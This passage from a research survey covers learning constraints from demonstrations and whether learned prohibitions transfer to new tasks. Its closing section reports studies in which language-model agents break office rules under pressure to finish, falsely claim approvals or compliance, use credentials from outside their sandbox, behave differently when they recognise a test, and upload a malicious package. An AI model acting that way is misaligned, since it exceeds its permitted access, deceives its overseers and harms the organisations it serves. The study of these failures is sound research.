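Another way to bound the share is to test the finished agent. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, take a trained policy as given and run it on a random sample of tasks. The user chooses a performance threshold B. The method then gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy's expected performance on a new task from the same distribution is at least B. It works in two stages:

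1. For each sampled task, calculate a lower bound on the policy's expected performance from repeated runs.
2. Combine these bounds into one for the next task, allowing for both the limited number of tasks and the limited number of runs on each.

Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to take five steps along a track and may slip off at each step with probability p. Each value of p counts as a separate task, and the chance of success is (1 − p)⁵. If the threshold B is 0.5, the agent meets it when p is below about 13%. They sampled 250 values of p and ran the agent 1,000 times on each. Their lower bound, at 99% confidence, was close to the true share of tasks that met each threshold.

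The same method could certify obedience on tasks of fixed length if performance were scored as 1 for an episode without a breach and 0 otherwise. Even if all 250 tasks passed and the evaluator knew the exact performance on each, the evaluator could conclude with 99% confidence only that at least 98.2% of new tasks would pass. Lowering the upper bound on failures to 1% would take 459 tasks, all passing.

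The number of tasks needed does not depend on how complicated the agent or its world is, which makes the approach attractive for large neural networks. However, someone must be able to recognise a breach in the test runs. People who use inverse constraint learning because they cannot write the prohibition down may have to judge each run by eye.

### Counting visits

Guarantees can also count visits to states and actions. Yue and colleagues, in the paper that sorts actions into expert-consistent, constraint-violating and non-critical ones, bound the error in the learned cost of each state-action pair. After N visits to the pair, the error is at most

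min{σ√(ℓ/2N), C_max}.

C_max is the highest cost the learner considers possible, ℓ grows with the logarithm of N, and σ depends on the problem. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many visits. For a pair the learner has never visited, the bound is C_max, so the cost could be anything from zero to C_max.

To work out the cost of an action, the learner has to estimate where the action leads and what the expert would do there. Each visit gives a sample of the next state and of the expert's choice. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value, converts the number of samples into a margin of error for both estimates. Yue and colleagues then prove how far these errors can shift the calculated reward advantages, and how far the shifted advantages can change the costs.

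The constant σ can be very large because it is roughly proportional to the highest reward divided by the smallest nonzero reward advantage, and it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a smallest advantage of 0.1, σ is about 3,500. In a world with 400 state-action pairs, the learner would have to visit a pair about 320 million times before the bound fell below C_max at 95% confidence. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the bound scales than for calculating its actual value.

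Yue and colleagues use these bounds to decide where the learner should sample next. Their simpler method, BEAR, repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the error bound for every state-action pair from the visits so far.
2. Treat the bound as a reward, and train an exploration policy to collect as much of it as possible.
3. Run this policy, and record the next states and the expert's choices.
4. Update the estimates, and stop when the largest bound divided by 1 − γ is below a target.

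Pairs without any visits have the highest bound, so the exploration policy moves toward them if it can reach them. The number of samples BEAR needs is proportional to the number of state-action pairs and inversely proportional to the square of the target error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the example above needs about 500 billion samples for a target error of 1 in the total discounted cost, whose maximum is 10.

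BEAR uses many samples on behaviour that no sensible policy would produce. The other method, PCSE, explores only with policies whose estimated reward and cost are close to those of the best policy, and it narrows the selection as the estimates improve. PCSE's sample bound is never higher than BEAR's, and is lower when suboptimal actions have a clearly higher cost than the best ones. In the gridworlds, PCSE learned fastest of the six methods.

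PCSE needs fewer samples because it ignores areas that offer little reward on the training task. A new task may make those areas attractive, so the samples PCSE skips could be the ones the new task requires. BEAR explores more widely and would learn more about the dynamics there. Neither method would reveal a prohibition that is slack on the training task, however many samples it took.

With both methods, the learner also explores places that nobody has shown to be safe. Zhang and colleagues consider violations during such exploration one of the main drawbacks of learning constraints online.

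### When the new tasks come from a different source

Suppose the training tasks follow a distribution P and the new tasks follow a distribution Q. Let v(τ) be the agent's violation cost on task τ, which is never negative, and let w be the largest value of Q(τ)/P(τ) for any task. None of the papers above states the following bound in this form, but it takes only one line of algebra:

E_Q[v] = Σ Q(τ)v(τ) = Σ (Q(τ)/P(τ)) P(τ)v(τ) ≤ w E_P[v].

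If tasks like C make up 1% of training and 20% of deployment, and the other tasks become rarer, w is 20. An average of 0.5 forbidden steps per task in training then guarantees an average of at most 10 in deployment. The average reaches 10 if all the forbidden steps happen on tasks like C, because those tasks then average 50 each, and 20% of 50 is 10.

The violation cost has to be non-negative because otherwise extra caution on one task could offset a breach on another. If half the training tasks had a cost of −1 and the other half a cost of 1, the training average would be zero. A deployment with only the second half would have an average cost of 1, and no multiple of the training average could bound it.

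If a kind of task never occurs in training but does occur in deployment, Q/P is infinite and so is the bound. We can get a finite bound by treating the missing tasks separately and assuming the worst about them. Suppose 5% of the new tasks are of kinds that never occurred in training, the other kinds are at most four times as common as in training, and no task has more than 100 forbidden steps. The average is then at most 4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. The missing kinds contribute 5 of that 7, and more training on the familiar tasks would not reduce their share of the bound below 5.

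Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, uses a similar ratio for states and actions. The ratio is how often the new policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is called the concentrability coefficient. If it is 10, the average error under the new policy is at most 10 times the average error on the data.

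For learned prohibitions, the ratio for tasks is more informative than the ratio for states and actions. An expert demonstrating task A or task B never enters X, so the concentrability coefficient for the shortcut on C is infinite in both cases, even though only B reveals the prohibition. If a learner explores X by itself on task A, the coefficient becomes finite, but the learner still learns nothing about whether X is forbidden. Coverage has to include incentives, which are described by a reward function but not by a list of visited states.

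### Recent bounds for unfamiliar tasks

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the density ratio with a measure of distance between the old and new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a disturbance. Tasks differ in how they penalise deviations from zero. An ordinary controller maximises the expected reward, while a safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of limited total size.

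The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the best controller can change as the task changes. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of tasks, of the difference between their best controllers to the difference between the tasks. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger for safe controllers than for ordinary ones.

Suppose a learner matches the best controller on every training task, and the outputs of both change with the task at a rate of at most L (their Lipschitz constant). If the nearest training task is at a distance h, the learner's error on a new task is at most 2Lh. If safety makes L five times larger, the training tasks have to be five times closer together to give the same guarantee. When tasks vary along three dimensions, that takes about 125 times as many training tasks.

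The result is evidence that safe behaviour can be harder to transfer even when the agent imitates a safe teacher perfectly in training. It does not show how much harder for any particular learner, since a high Lipschitz constant in one part of the task space may not matter elsewhere. Safety here also means coping with disturbances, which is a different problem from inferring an unknown prohibition.

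For rewards, Villin and colleagues measure distance by information. Their bound on the loss under new dynamics multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the reward, which falls with more recordings per round, by a second factor. For each way the reward could vary, this factor divides how strongly the best policy under the new dynamics depends on that variation by how much information the demonstrations have provided about it. If the dependence is 2 and the accumulated information is 50, the ratio is 0.04, and doubling the information halves the ratio.

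The bound applies only after an initial phase has collected some information about everything that can be learned from the available dynamics. The amount required grows with the fourth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. Villin and colleagues found that much shorter initial phases worked well in practice.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compare explicit constraints with fixed reward corrections and bound the loss from using a learned cost under new dynamics. The loss is small if the old and new dynamics are similar and the learned cost is close to the true one. The theorem assumes that the learned cost already works well with the new reward under the old dynamics. This assumption fails in a move from task A to task C, so the theorem does not help there.

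The guarantee also assumes that every policy visits every safe state some minimum share of the time. This is plausible when episodes start in random states. With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, each state accounts for at least 0.1% of the discounted visits under any policy. If every episode starts in the same state and the agent can avoid a region, the minimum is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

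None of these results gives a useful limit on violations when a constraint was slack on every training task and binds on the new one. The distances they use compare dynamics, or the controllers for different tasks, but a small change in the reward can make a slack constraint bind. If the forbidden route on a task earns 3.9 and the best legal route earns 4, raising the forbidden route's reward by 0.2 makes the constraint bind.

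### The chance that a constraint never binds in training

Even when new tasks come from the training distribution, a constraint that rarely binds may not bind on any training task. The papers above do not calculate the probability of this, but the arithmetic is simple. If a constraint binds on a fraction q of tasks and the n training tasks are independent, the probability that it binds on none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

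| Share of tasks on which it binds | 100 training tasks | 300 training tasks | 1,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Real agents have to respect many prohibitions. If there are 20 and each binds on 1% of tasks, then on average about seven of them never bind in 100 training tasks. These figures are optimistic, because a prohibition that binds once may still be hard to infer from that one demonstration.

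Independence between tasks matters a great deal. Developers often produce tasks by varying a few templates, and a constraint that binds on one variant of a template probably binds on most of the others. Suppose 100 tasks come from 10 templates, and the constraint binds on every variant of 1% of all possible templates and on no others. The chance that the constraint binds on none of the 100 tasks is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

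Usually q is unknown. If the constraint never bound in n independent tasks, the rule of three gives an upper limit on q of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5%. After 100 tasks with no sign of a constraint, one can be 95% confident that constraints bind on no more than about 3% of tasks from the same distribution. Using the rule doesn't require knowing what the constraints are, only checking that an optimal expert never passed up a higher reward. But 3% may be far too high for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day.

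When some constraints have already appeared, the Good–Turing estimate is more useful. I. J. Good developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It equals the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If four prohibitions each bound on exactly one of 100 tasks, the estimate is 4/100, so about one new task in 25 should reveal another prohibition.

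A prohibition that binds on a fraction q of tasks binds on exactly one of n tasks with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that it stays slack on the first n − 1 tasks and binds on the nth. Adding this up over all prohibitions, including those nobody has thought of, gives the expected number that bind for the first time on the nth task.

The estimate assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution and that an analyst can tell which prohibition caused each detour. It is noisy when the counts are small. If no prohibition has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the risk may not be.

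These numbers depend on the designer taking tasks as they come. A designer who can choose tasks may do better by replacing half of the ordinary ones with tasks whose rewards lead the agent through states that the experts have so far avoided. If a constraint binds on 1% of the ordinary tasks and 10% of the chosen ones, it binds on 5.5% overall, and the chance of missing it in 100 tasks falls from 37% to 0.35%. Ordinary tasks are then half as common in training as in deployment, so by the density-ratio bound the guarantee for them becomes at most twice as loose. The chosen tasks help only with constraints that their rewards happen to give the agent a reason to violate.

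## Transfer experiments with simulated agents and robots

Experiments could measure the risk that the mathematical guarantees do not rule out. In a simulator, researchers write the true constraint themselves, so they can count violations exactly and choose training tasks on which the constraint makes no difference. Most transfer experiments have instead used a constraint that already binds in training, then changed the goal, the dynamics or the robot's body.

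### New goals and different traffic

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on new tasks and on new dynamics. Their gridworlds were ten cells by ten, with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells placed at random. The agent earned a reward for reaching goal cells, and four constraints capped how often it could visit the limited cells. The experts in each grid obeyed the same caps but valued the goals slightly differently.

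Lindner and colleagues compared it with three methods that use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a penalty. The first infers a separate reward for each expert and adds the average to the reward of the new task. The second infers a separate reward for each expert plus one penalty that they all share. The third receives the experts' true rewards, so it only has to infer the shared penalty. They also included an idealised form of imitation, which stores the experts' exact policies and picks the one that earns the most on the new task.

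Each gridworld test ran on 100 random grids. In the test of new goals, the goals moved to different cells after training. In the test of new dynamics, a random action replaced the agent's chosen action 20% of the time during training, but never afterwards.

The driving tests used a simulated four-way intersection. Each driver had a destination and its own preferences for speed and heading. The true constraints allowed speeding in at most 20% of time steps, driving too close to another car in at most 20%, leaving the road in at most 10% and colliding in at most 5%. In the new-task test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. In the new-dynamics test, it learned among defensive drivers, who stay far from other cars, and then drove among aggressive ones.

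| Test | CoCoRL | Inferred penalties | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, nothing changed | safe | many violations | same as CoCoRL |
| Grid, new goals | safe | unsafe | same as CoCoRL |
| Grid, no random moves | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Intersection, nothing changed | safe, sometimes stood still | often unsafe | safe, higher reward than CoCoRL |
| Intersection, going straight | safe, sometimes stood still | more violations than before | could not do the task |
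| Intersection, aggressive traffic | safe, sometimes stood still | often unsafe | unsafe |

Lindner and colleagues plot the violations as curves without listing the values. In the table, "safe" means within the limits, so a car that collided in 4% of time steps would count as safe.

The penalty methods usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but ignored the speed limit and the distance rule, which conflicted with the reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest that violations became more frequent on the new driving task because the penalty was no longer the right size. Task C has the same problem, since a penalty of 2 for entering X is too small there. More demonstrations did not solve the problem. In grids where nothing changed, the method that knew the experts' rewards kept earning high rewards and breaking the constraints. The other two methods eventually became safe but earned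 less than a safe agent could.

Imitation failed at the intersection because none of the stored policies went straight. In the grid without random moves, it probably failed because of the caps. In the noisy grid, some of an expert's attempts to enter a limited cell fail. A stored policy makes the same attempts in the new grid, where they all succeed, so it can visit the cell more often than the cap allows. CoCoRL avoids this by recalculating how often a policy would visit each cell under the new dynamics.

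The grid test with new goals is weaker evidence for CoCoRL than it looks. Imitation did equally well there, so an agent could pass by repeating something an expert had already done. Going straight through the intersection is a better test because no expert had done it.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward at the intersection. With fewer, the hull was small, and the car sometimes had to fall back on waiting before the intersection, which earned no reward. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy the optimiser found in the hull was safe. But the low violation rates also include the runs in which the car only waited, and the designers had to supply this safe fallback themselves.

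### One task or ten in a maze

Kim and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a maze whose walls it could walk through. Each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. In each of ten tasks, the ant started in the top left or bottom left and had to reach a particular cell in the rightmost column. Its reward rose as it got closer to the goal, so an ant that ignored the walls would walk straight through them. Kim and colleagues trained the expert policies with the true walls.

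The learner trained its policies for all ten tasks in an open space and never entered the true maze. After one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations. The constraint network took longer to learn where the walls were, and its final map was approximately right.

The early match is weak evidence that the learned constraint was accurate. To save training time, Kim and colleagues started each round by having the policies copy the demonstrations, so the policies could have avoided the walls before the network had located them. Behaviour on the training tasks alone therefore could not show when the constraint became accurate.

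A network that learned from only one task marked nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network for each task and combined them by taking either the average or the strictest answer for each cell. The strictest answer forbids a cell if any network does, and the average forbids it if most do. Both combinations gave poor maps, probably because each network was too strict on its own.

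This is good evidence that demonstrations of several tasks remove false prohibitions. It does not show that the constraint would hold on a new task, because the ten test tasks were also the training tasks. Kim and colleagues could have trained on nine tasks and tested on the tenth, holding out each task in turn. If the ant's direct route crossed a particular wall only in the held-out task, that wall would have been slack in training and binding in the test.

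### Moving a constraint to another body

An earlier experiment with the same kind of robot did include new agents. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) adapted Scobee and Sastry's method to neural networks and trained it on an ant that earned more reward the further it moved from its starting area. The constraint forbade every position with an x-coordinate below −3. They placed this region behind the ant because walking backwards was easier than walking forwards, so the constraint was binding in training.

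Anwar and colleagues then kept the constraint network fixed and used it to train two other robots. One was an ant with two disabled legs. The other was a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the constraint binds there too. The point robot does not have the ant's joints, so for this test they first retrained the network using only the ant's x and y coordinates.

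With the new method's constraint, both robots performed about as well as experts. With constraints from two simpler methods, they never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, even though that agent earned little because the test environment ended an episode at the first violation. The simpler methods had evidently forbidden a lot of safe ground.

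One of these simpler methods, adapted from a popular imitation algorithm, had done as well as the new method on the original ant task. It was too strict, but this showed only when the robot or the reward changed.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, moved a constraint between bodies too, but learned it from feedback on the agent's own behaviour. Their method repeats four steps:

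1. Let the agent act with its current policy, and select runs that contain enough states unlike those already labelled.
2. Divide each selected run into segments. An evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
3. Give every step the label of its segment, and train a classifier on the steps.
4. Assign a cost of 1 to each step that the classifier considers more likely unsafe than safe, and train the policy to keep the total cost below a limit.

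An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so the step is always labelled correctly. A safe step can be labelled wrongly if its segment also contains an unsafe one. For example, a safe step that appears in six unsafe segments and four safe ones gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that with ideal training these are the only errors, so a policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true one. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and action. A new task that leads the agent to unlabelled states breaks this assumption.

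The transfer test used a cost function learned with the point robot to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch. It excluded measurements of the robot's own speed and acceleration, leaving the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles. The two tasks were Circle, which restricts the robot's position, and Goal, which has obstacles and allows a total cost of up to 40. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

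| Task | Measure | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with the transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% ± 0.09% | 0.18% ± 0.05% |
| Goal | Reward | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Goal | Total cost | 40.9 ± 4.8 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |

On Circle, Doggo with the transferred constraint broke the true constraint less often but earned 26% less reward. This is consistent with a cost function that errs towards caution, which we would expect because the evaluator labelled whole episodes on that task. On Goal, the evaluator labelled individual steps, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. A script that knew the true cost provided all the feedback, so human mistakes and disagreements did not affect the results.

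Feedback has an advantage over demonstrations when a constraint is slack. An expert on task A never enters X, but an agent early in training may wander into it, and an evaluator can then label X unsafe. Once the agent has learned the short route around X, it stops going there and gets no more of these labels. Whether feedback reveals a slack prohibition therefore depends on how widely the agent explores. Chirra and colleagues did not test this, because Doggo had the same tasks as the point robot.

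Labels for individual collisions also avoid some of the dependence on the agent's body that Qadri and colleagues found with their agile and less agile cars. Labels for longer segments can bring some of that dependence back because they include the approach to a collision.

### Separating the prohibition from the old task

The methods of Kim and colleagues and of Anwar and colleagues require the training task's reward as an input. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, relax this requirement. Their method first infers one overall reward that explains the demonstrations. It then searches a family of task rewards chosen by the designer, such as those that depend only on the distance to the goal, and picks the one whose policy comes closest to the expert's. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint. On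 a new task, training finds a new multiplier for this constraint, as Hugessen and colleagues later proposed for learned penalties.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each:

| Task | Constraint | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an object on a tray | the object must not tilt by more than 15° | two new objects, new starts and goals |
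| Move along a wall | stay between 0.1 and 0.15 units from the wall | 100 randomly curved walls |
| Wipe a surface | keep pressing with at least a minimum force | 100 randomly curved surfaces |

All three constraints probably bind in training, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal would not do what they require. Moving a tray quickly tilts the object on it, and following a curved wall takes longer than going straight.

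The method had the lowest violation rate of the six tested on every task. For the tray, Jang and colleagues generated 6,000 test environments and counted a run as successful if the object arrived upright. The method's success rate reached 89.1%. With the new objects, it was up to 72% higher than that of the next-best method, by Anwar and colleagues. Three of the other methods did about equally well when the starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects.

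A separate test in 100 simple reaching environments suggests why. Jang and colleagues measured the correlation between the true task reward and each method's learned constraint. The correlation was close to zero for their method and much higher for the others, so the other constraints still contained part of the old task. Such a constraint can discourage an agent from doing what a new task requires. The test is useful for diagnosing a method in a simulator, but it requires knowing the true task reward.

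Jang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. The expert for this tray task was a policy they had trained on the arm for six hours. In another test, the arm used a policy trained in simulation to move a ball along a new curved wall, about 10 centimetres from it. These tests show that the method can work on physical hardware, but they report only example runs, not success rates.

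Peng and Billard tested a more modest change. A robot arm had to reach a target without passing close to or over four cups, and they tested the learned constraint with shifted starting points and targets. The controller moved the arm straight toward the target and turned it aside near the edge of the learned forbidden region, which guaranteed that the arm would not enter that region. The arm also avoided the cups after the shift. The constraint was binding in training, since the method finds forbidden points only on paths that outperform the demonstrations.

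Peng and Billard give no violation rates for this test. Success is less surprising if the learned region was too large, as it was in their task of reaching around obstacles. An oversized region can keep the arm away from the cups after a small shift, but it can also stop the arm from reaching a new target close to them.

*ILCL* (2025) extends constraint learning to rules about what happens over time, such as a required order of events. Such a rule can also be slack, if the required order is also the fastest. The study tests transfer by training new policies in randomly generated environments, and it counts an episode as a violation if any step breaks the rule. This is stricter than the measure Jang and colleagues use, which is the share of steps in violation. If 1% of steps are violations and each episode has 100 steps, anywhere from 1% to 100% of episodes could contain one.

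*DIAL* (distribution-informed adaptive learning; Yoo and Seo, 2025) uses imitation learning to infer a distribution over the constraints that several tasks share. After demonstrations of task A, a distribution could represent uncertainty about whether X is forbidden, which a single constraint cannot do. The agent would still need a default for how to act on task C under that uncertainty.

### Tests in which a slack constraint becomes binding

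The table below covers the six studies that describe their test tasks in enough detail to judge. The answers come from each experiment's rewards, layouts and results, not from measurements of how much compliance reduced task performance, so some are uncertain.

| Experiment | What changed | Binding in training? | Binding only in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, grids | goals | depends on the grid | probably in some grids, by chance |
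| Lindner and colleagues, grids | random moves removed | depends on the grid | possibly in some grids |
| Lindner and colleagues, intersection | destination | yes for speeding, unclear for collisions | no sign of it |
| Lindner and colleagues, intersection | other drivers | yes for speeding, unclear for distance | possibly for distance |
| Kim and colleagues, maze | nothing | yes, for walls on a direct route | no |
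| Anwar and colleagues, ant | body, and in one test the reward | yes | no |
| Jang and colleagues, three tasks | objects, surfaces, starts and goals | probably | no |
| Peng and Billard, cups | starts and targets | yes | no |
| Chirra and colleagues, Doggo | body | probably | no |

None of the six studies was designed to test a constraint that was slack on every training task and binding on the new one. The grids with new goals come closest. If Lindner and colleagues placed the goals and limited cells independently, one or two of the ten limited cells in a typical grid had no goal in training but had one in the test. A cap on visits to such a cell could easily have been slack in training and binding in the test. However, the results are averages over all the grids, so they do not show how the methods performed in these cases.

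The change in traffic may have had a similar effect. Defensive drivers keep their distance, so a car among them might rarely have gained anything by getting too close to another. Among aggressive drivers, keeping the same distance could mean waiting much longer.

The missing test matters less for CoCoRL, whose safety guarantee holds for any new reward, than for most of the other methods, which learn little from a constraint that is slack during training. Researchers understandably choose training tasks on which the constraint binds, but their good results then apply only to prohibitions that some expert had to give up reward to obey.

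The missing experiment could use existing robots. In Anwar and colleagues' study, the ant was rewarded for moving away in any direction. In Kim and colleagues' single-task experiments, it was rewarded for moving in the positive x direction. An ant with that second reward would walk away from the region below −3 whether or not the region was forbidden, so the constraint would be slack. Researchers could learn one constraint from each ant and test each constraint on the point robot that has to move in a circle. The forbidden region and the test would be the same in both cases, so any difference in violations would come from the demonstrations.

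Researchers could also train the point robot once with the true constraint and once with none, and compare the rewards without ending episodes early. This would measure how much reward the robot loses by complying with the constraint on the test task.

### What the simulations cannot show

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided that the old and new tasks shared a constraint, and wrote the simulator or set up the robot accordingly. Outside a laboratory, that assumption could be wrong, because a rule that people follow in one kitchen or on one road may not apply in the next. Successful transfer in a simulator is no evidence about whether it does.

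The researchers also used their knowledge of the constraint to choose the learner's inputs. CoCoRL's four features at the intersection were exactly the quantities that the true constraints limited. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues gave the network only the coordinates, and Chirra and colleagues removed the measurements specific to one body. These choices are reasonable, but much of the transfer depends on them. Someone who does not know the prohibition would have to guess which features it depends on.

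In the transfer tests, trained policies or automatic controllers gave the demonstrations, and a script labelled the point robot's behaviour. Because no people gave demonstrations or feedback, the data lack the habits and misunderstandings that make human examples harder to interpret. The experts were also trained or programmed with the exact constraint, including the parts that never affected their behaviour.

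The number of runs limits how well the tests can detect rare failures. Lindner and colleagues ran each driving test with five random seeds. Even if none of five independent runs broke a constraint, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With no violations on 100 grids, the limit would be about 3%. Both limits apply only to tasks generated in the same way as those tested, not to a task that someone designs, or an optimiser finds, because it rewards breaking the constraint.

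## Language-model agents whose rules meet tasks that reward breaking them

Few robot experiments have tested a prohibition that becomes binding only in the new task, but researchers do test language-model agents this way. They give an agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule.

The analogy with inverse constraint learning is partial. A language model learns much of what is acceptable from examples that cover only some situations, and a new job can bring incentives that none of the examples contained. If an office agent has paid a thousand invoices that all had both required signatures, we can't tell from its record what it will do when a signature is missing.

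The analogy fails because people can state a rule to a language model in words. A learner that has seen only task A cannot find out that X is forbidden, whereas a language model can read a sentence that forbids X, quote it correctly and still break the rule. Office tasks also rarely come with a reward function, so we can usually tell that obeying a rule hurts the agent's results, but not by how much. Outsiders seldom see a model's training data, so they can't check whether a rule was ever binding in training.

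A breach has several possible explanations. Suppose an agent assigned to pay out a research grant does so with only one of the two required signatures. It may never have learned to apply such rules to this kind of task, even if it follows them elsewhere. It may have identified the rule as relevant but given more weight to finishing the job. Or it may have misread the situation, for example by mistaking an unrelated note for the second signature.

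Changing one part of the task at a time can help to separate these explanations. The table shows what each would predict.

| Change to the task | Rule not learned here | Rule outweighed | Situation misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make finishing the job less important | little effect | fewer breaches | little effect |
| Make the missing signature impossible to overlook | little effect | little effect | fewer breaches |
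| Move the same rule and incentive to a familiar kind of task | fewer breaches | little effect | little effect |

Another useful comparison is to run the same task with the rule deleted. If the agent acts exactly as before, the rule had no influence on it. Asking the model about the rule afterwards is a weaker test, because the question draws attention to the rule.

### Rules in an office's documents

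*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It contains 97 office scenarios set in seven invented organisations, each with staff, internal documents, chat messages and software tools. A user gives the agent an everyday job and leaves. The job involves something off limits, such as a payment without the right approval, records that the legal team has put on hold, or another team's running program.

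The agent can complete the job only by breaking the rule, and nobody is available to grant an exception. If it obeys, it must leave part of the job undone, but that part is usually small, and the agent can still do the rest and report what is missing.

Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and the tools show whether the rule applies to the item in question. In the second, the user states the same rule in the instructions. The third has no rule, so the action prohibited in the other two is legitimate.

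Lee and colleagues also varied the pressure to finish. Half of the runs with a rule included standing instructions to keep working, a sentence telling the agent not to stop until the job was fully done, and up to six automated reminders if it stopped early. The reminders included a notice that they did not come from the user. Software then checked whether the protected item had changed, so scoring did not require interpreting the agent's reasoning.

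The table shows how often agents broke the rule, both on average across the 12 open-weight models tested and for gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest rate.

| Where the rule appeared | All models, normal | All models, told to persist | gpt-oss-120b, normal | gpt-oss-120b, told to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 15.5% |

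Few of these breaches happened because the agent misread the rule. In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled runs, the agent had written the rule down before acting, according to a language model that classified the runs. Agents also rarely mistook a reminder for permission, doing so in 4 of the 91 sampled breaches that included one.

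The pressure to finish clearly matters, because adding it raises breaches by 11 points while the task and the rule stay the same. In 83% of the sampled breaches under pressure, the agent gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule. Messages with only the automated notice and no instruction to continue had no significant effect in 23 of 24 comparisons. These results are consistent with the agent knowing the rule but giving it too little weight, much like a penalty that is too small for the reward on task C.

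Weight alone explains the difference between the two rows less well. The job is equally valuable in both, yet agents broke the rule about seven times as often when it came from a document. They may have learned that a user's instructions are binding but not that an office procedure can override a user's request. In that case, they would understand the rule but not its authority. Alternatively, they may have learned that procedures can override requests but given documents less weight than users.

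A follow-up could separate these two possibilities by varying how much depends on finishing the job. If the breaches disappeared when little depended on it, the agents would have learned that documents count. If many agents still went ahead, about as often as with no rule, they probably would not have learned that.

The average also combines two very different groups. Without added pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. GLM 5.3 broke them in only 1.0% of tasks even when told to persist. Language models doing office work therefore do not inevitably break rules often, although the experiment does not show which part of the better models' training lowered their rates.

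Some agents also misrepresented what they had done. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B added a note falsely stating that a finance chief had approved a regulatory filing by email, then submitted the filing. In 12 of 20 sampled breaches, Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied. Cases like the false approval suggest that the agent had connected the rule with the task, because otherwise it would have had little reason to invent evidence of compliance.

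Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and only one software framework. They applied pressure through prompts, so a model trained to persist might behave differently.

### Agents that leave their sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. A task that is hard or impossible inside the sandbox gives the agent a reason to look outside it, which makes the boundary binding.

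Anthropic ran tests of this kind on its own models, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

That is a reduction of more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but the three figures alone do not identify its cause. The newer model may have learned that sandbox limits apply on this kind of task, it may give them more weight, or it may be better at recognising where the boundary lies. It may also have behaved well because it recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested influenced its choices in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic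 could check whether the improvement transfers by testing the model on another kind of limit, such as a spending cap, with the same pressure to finish.

Anthropic assessed several cybersecurity incidents that occurred outside such tests and identified two recurring problems in Claude models. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were operating on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious software package to a public repository.

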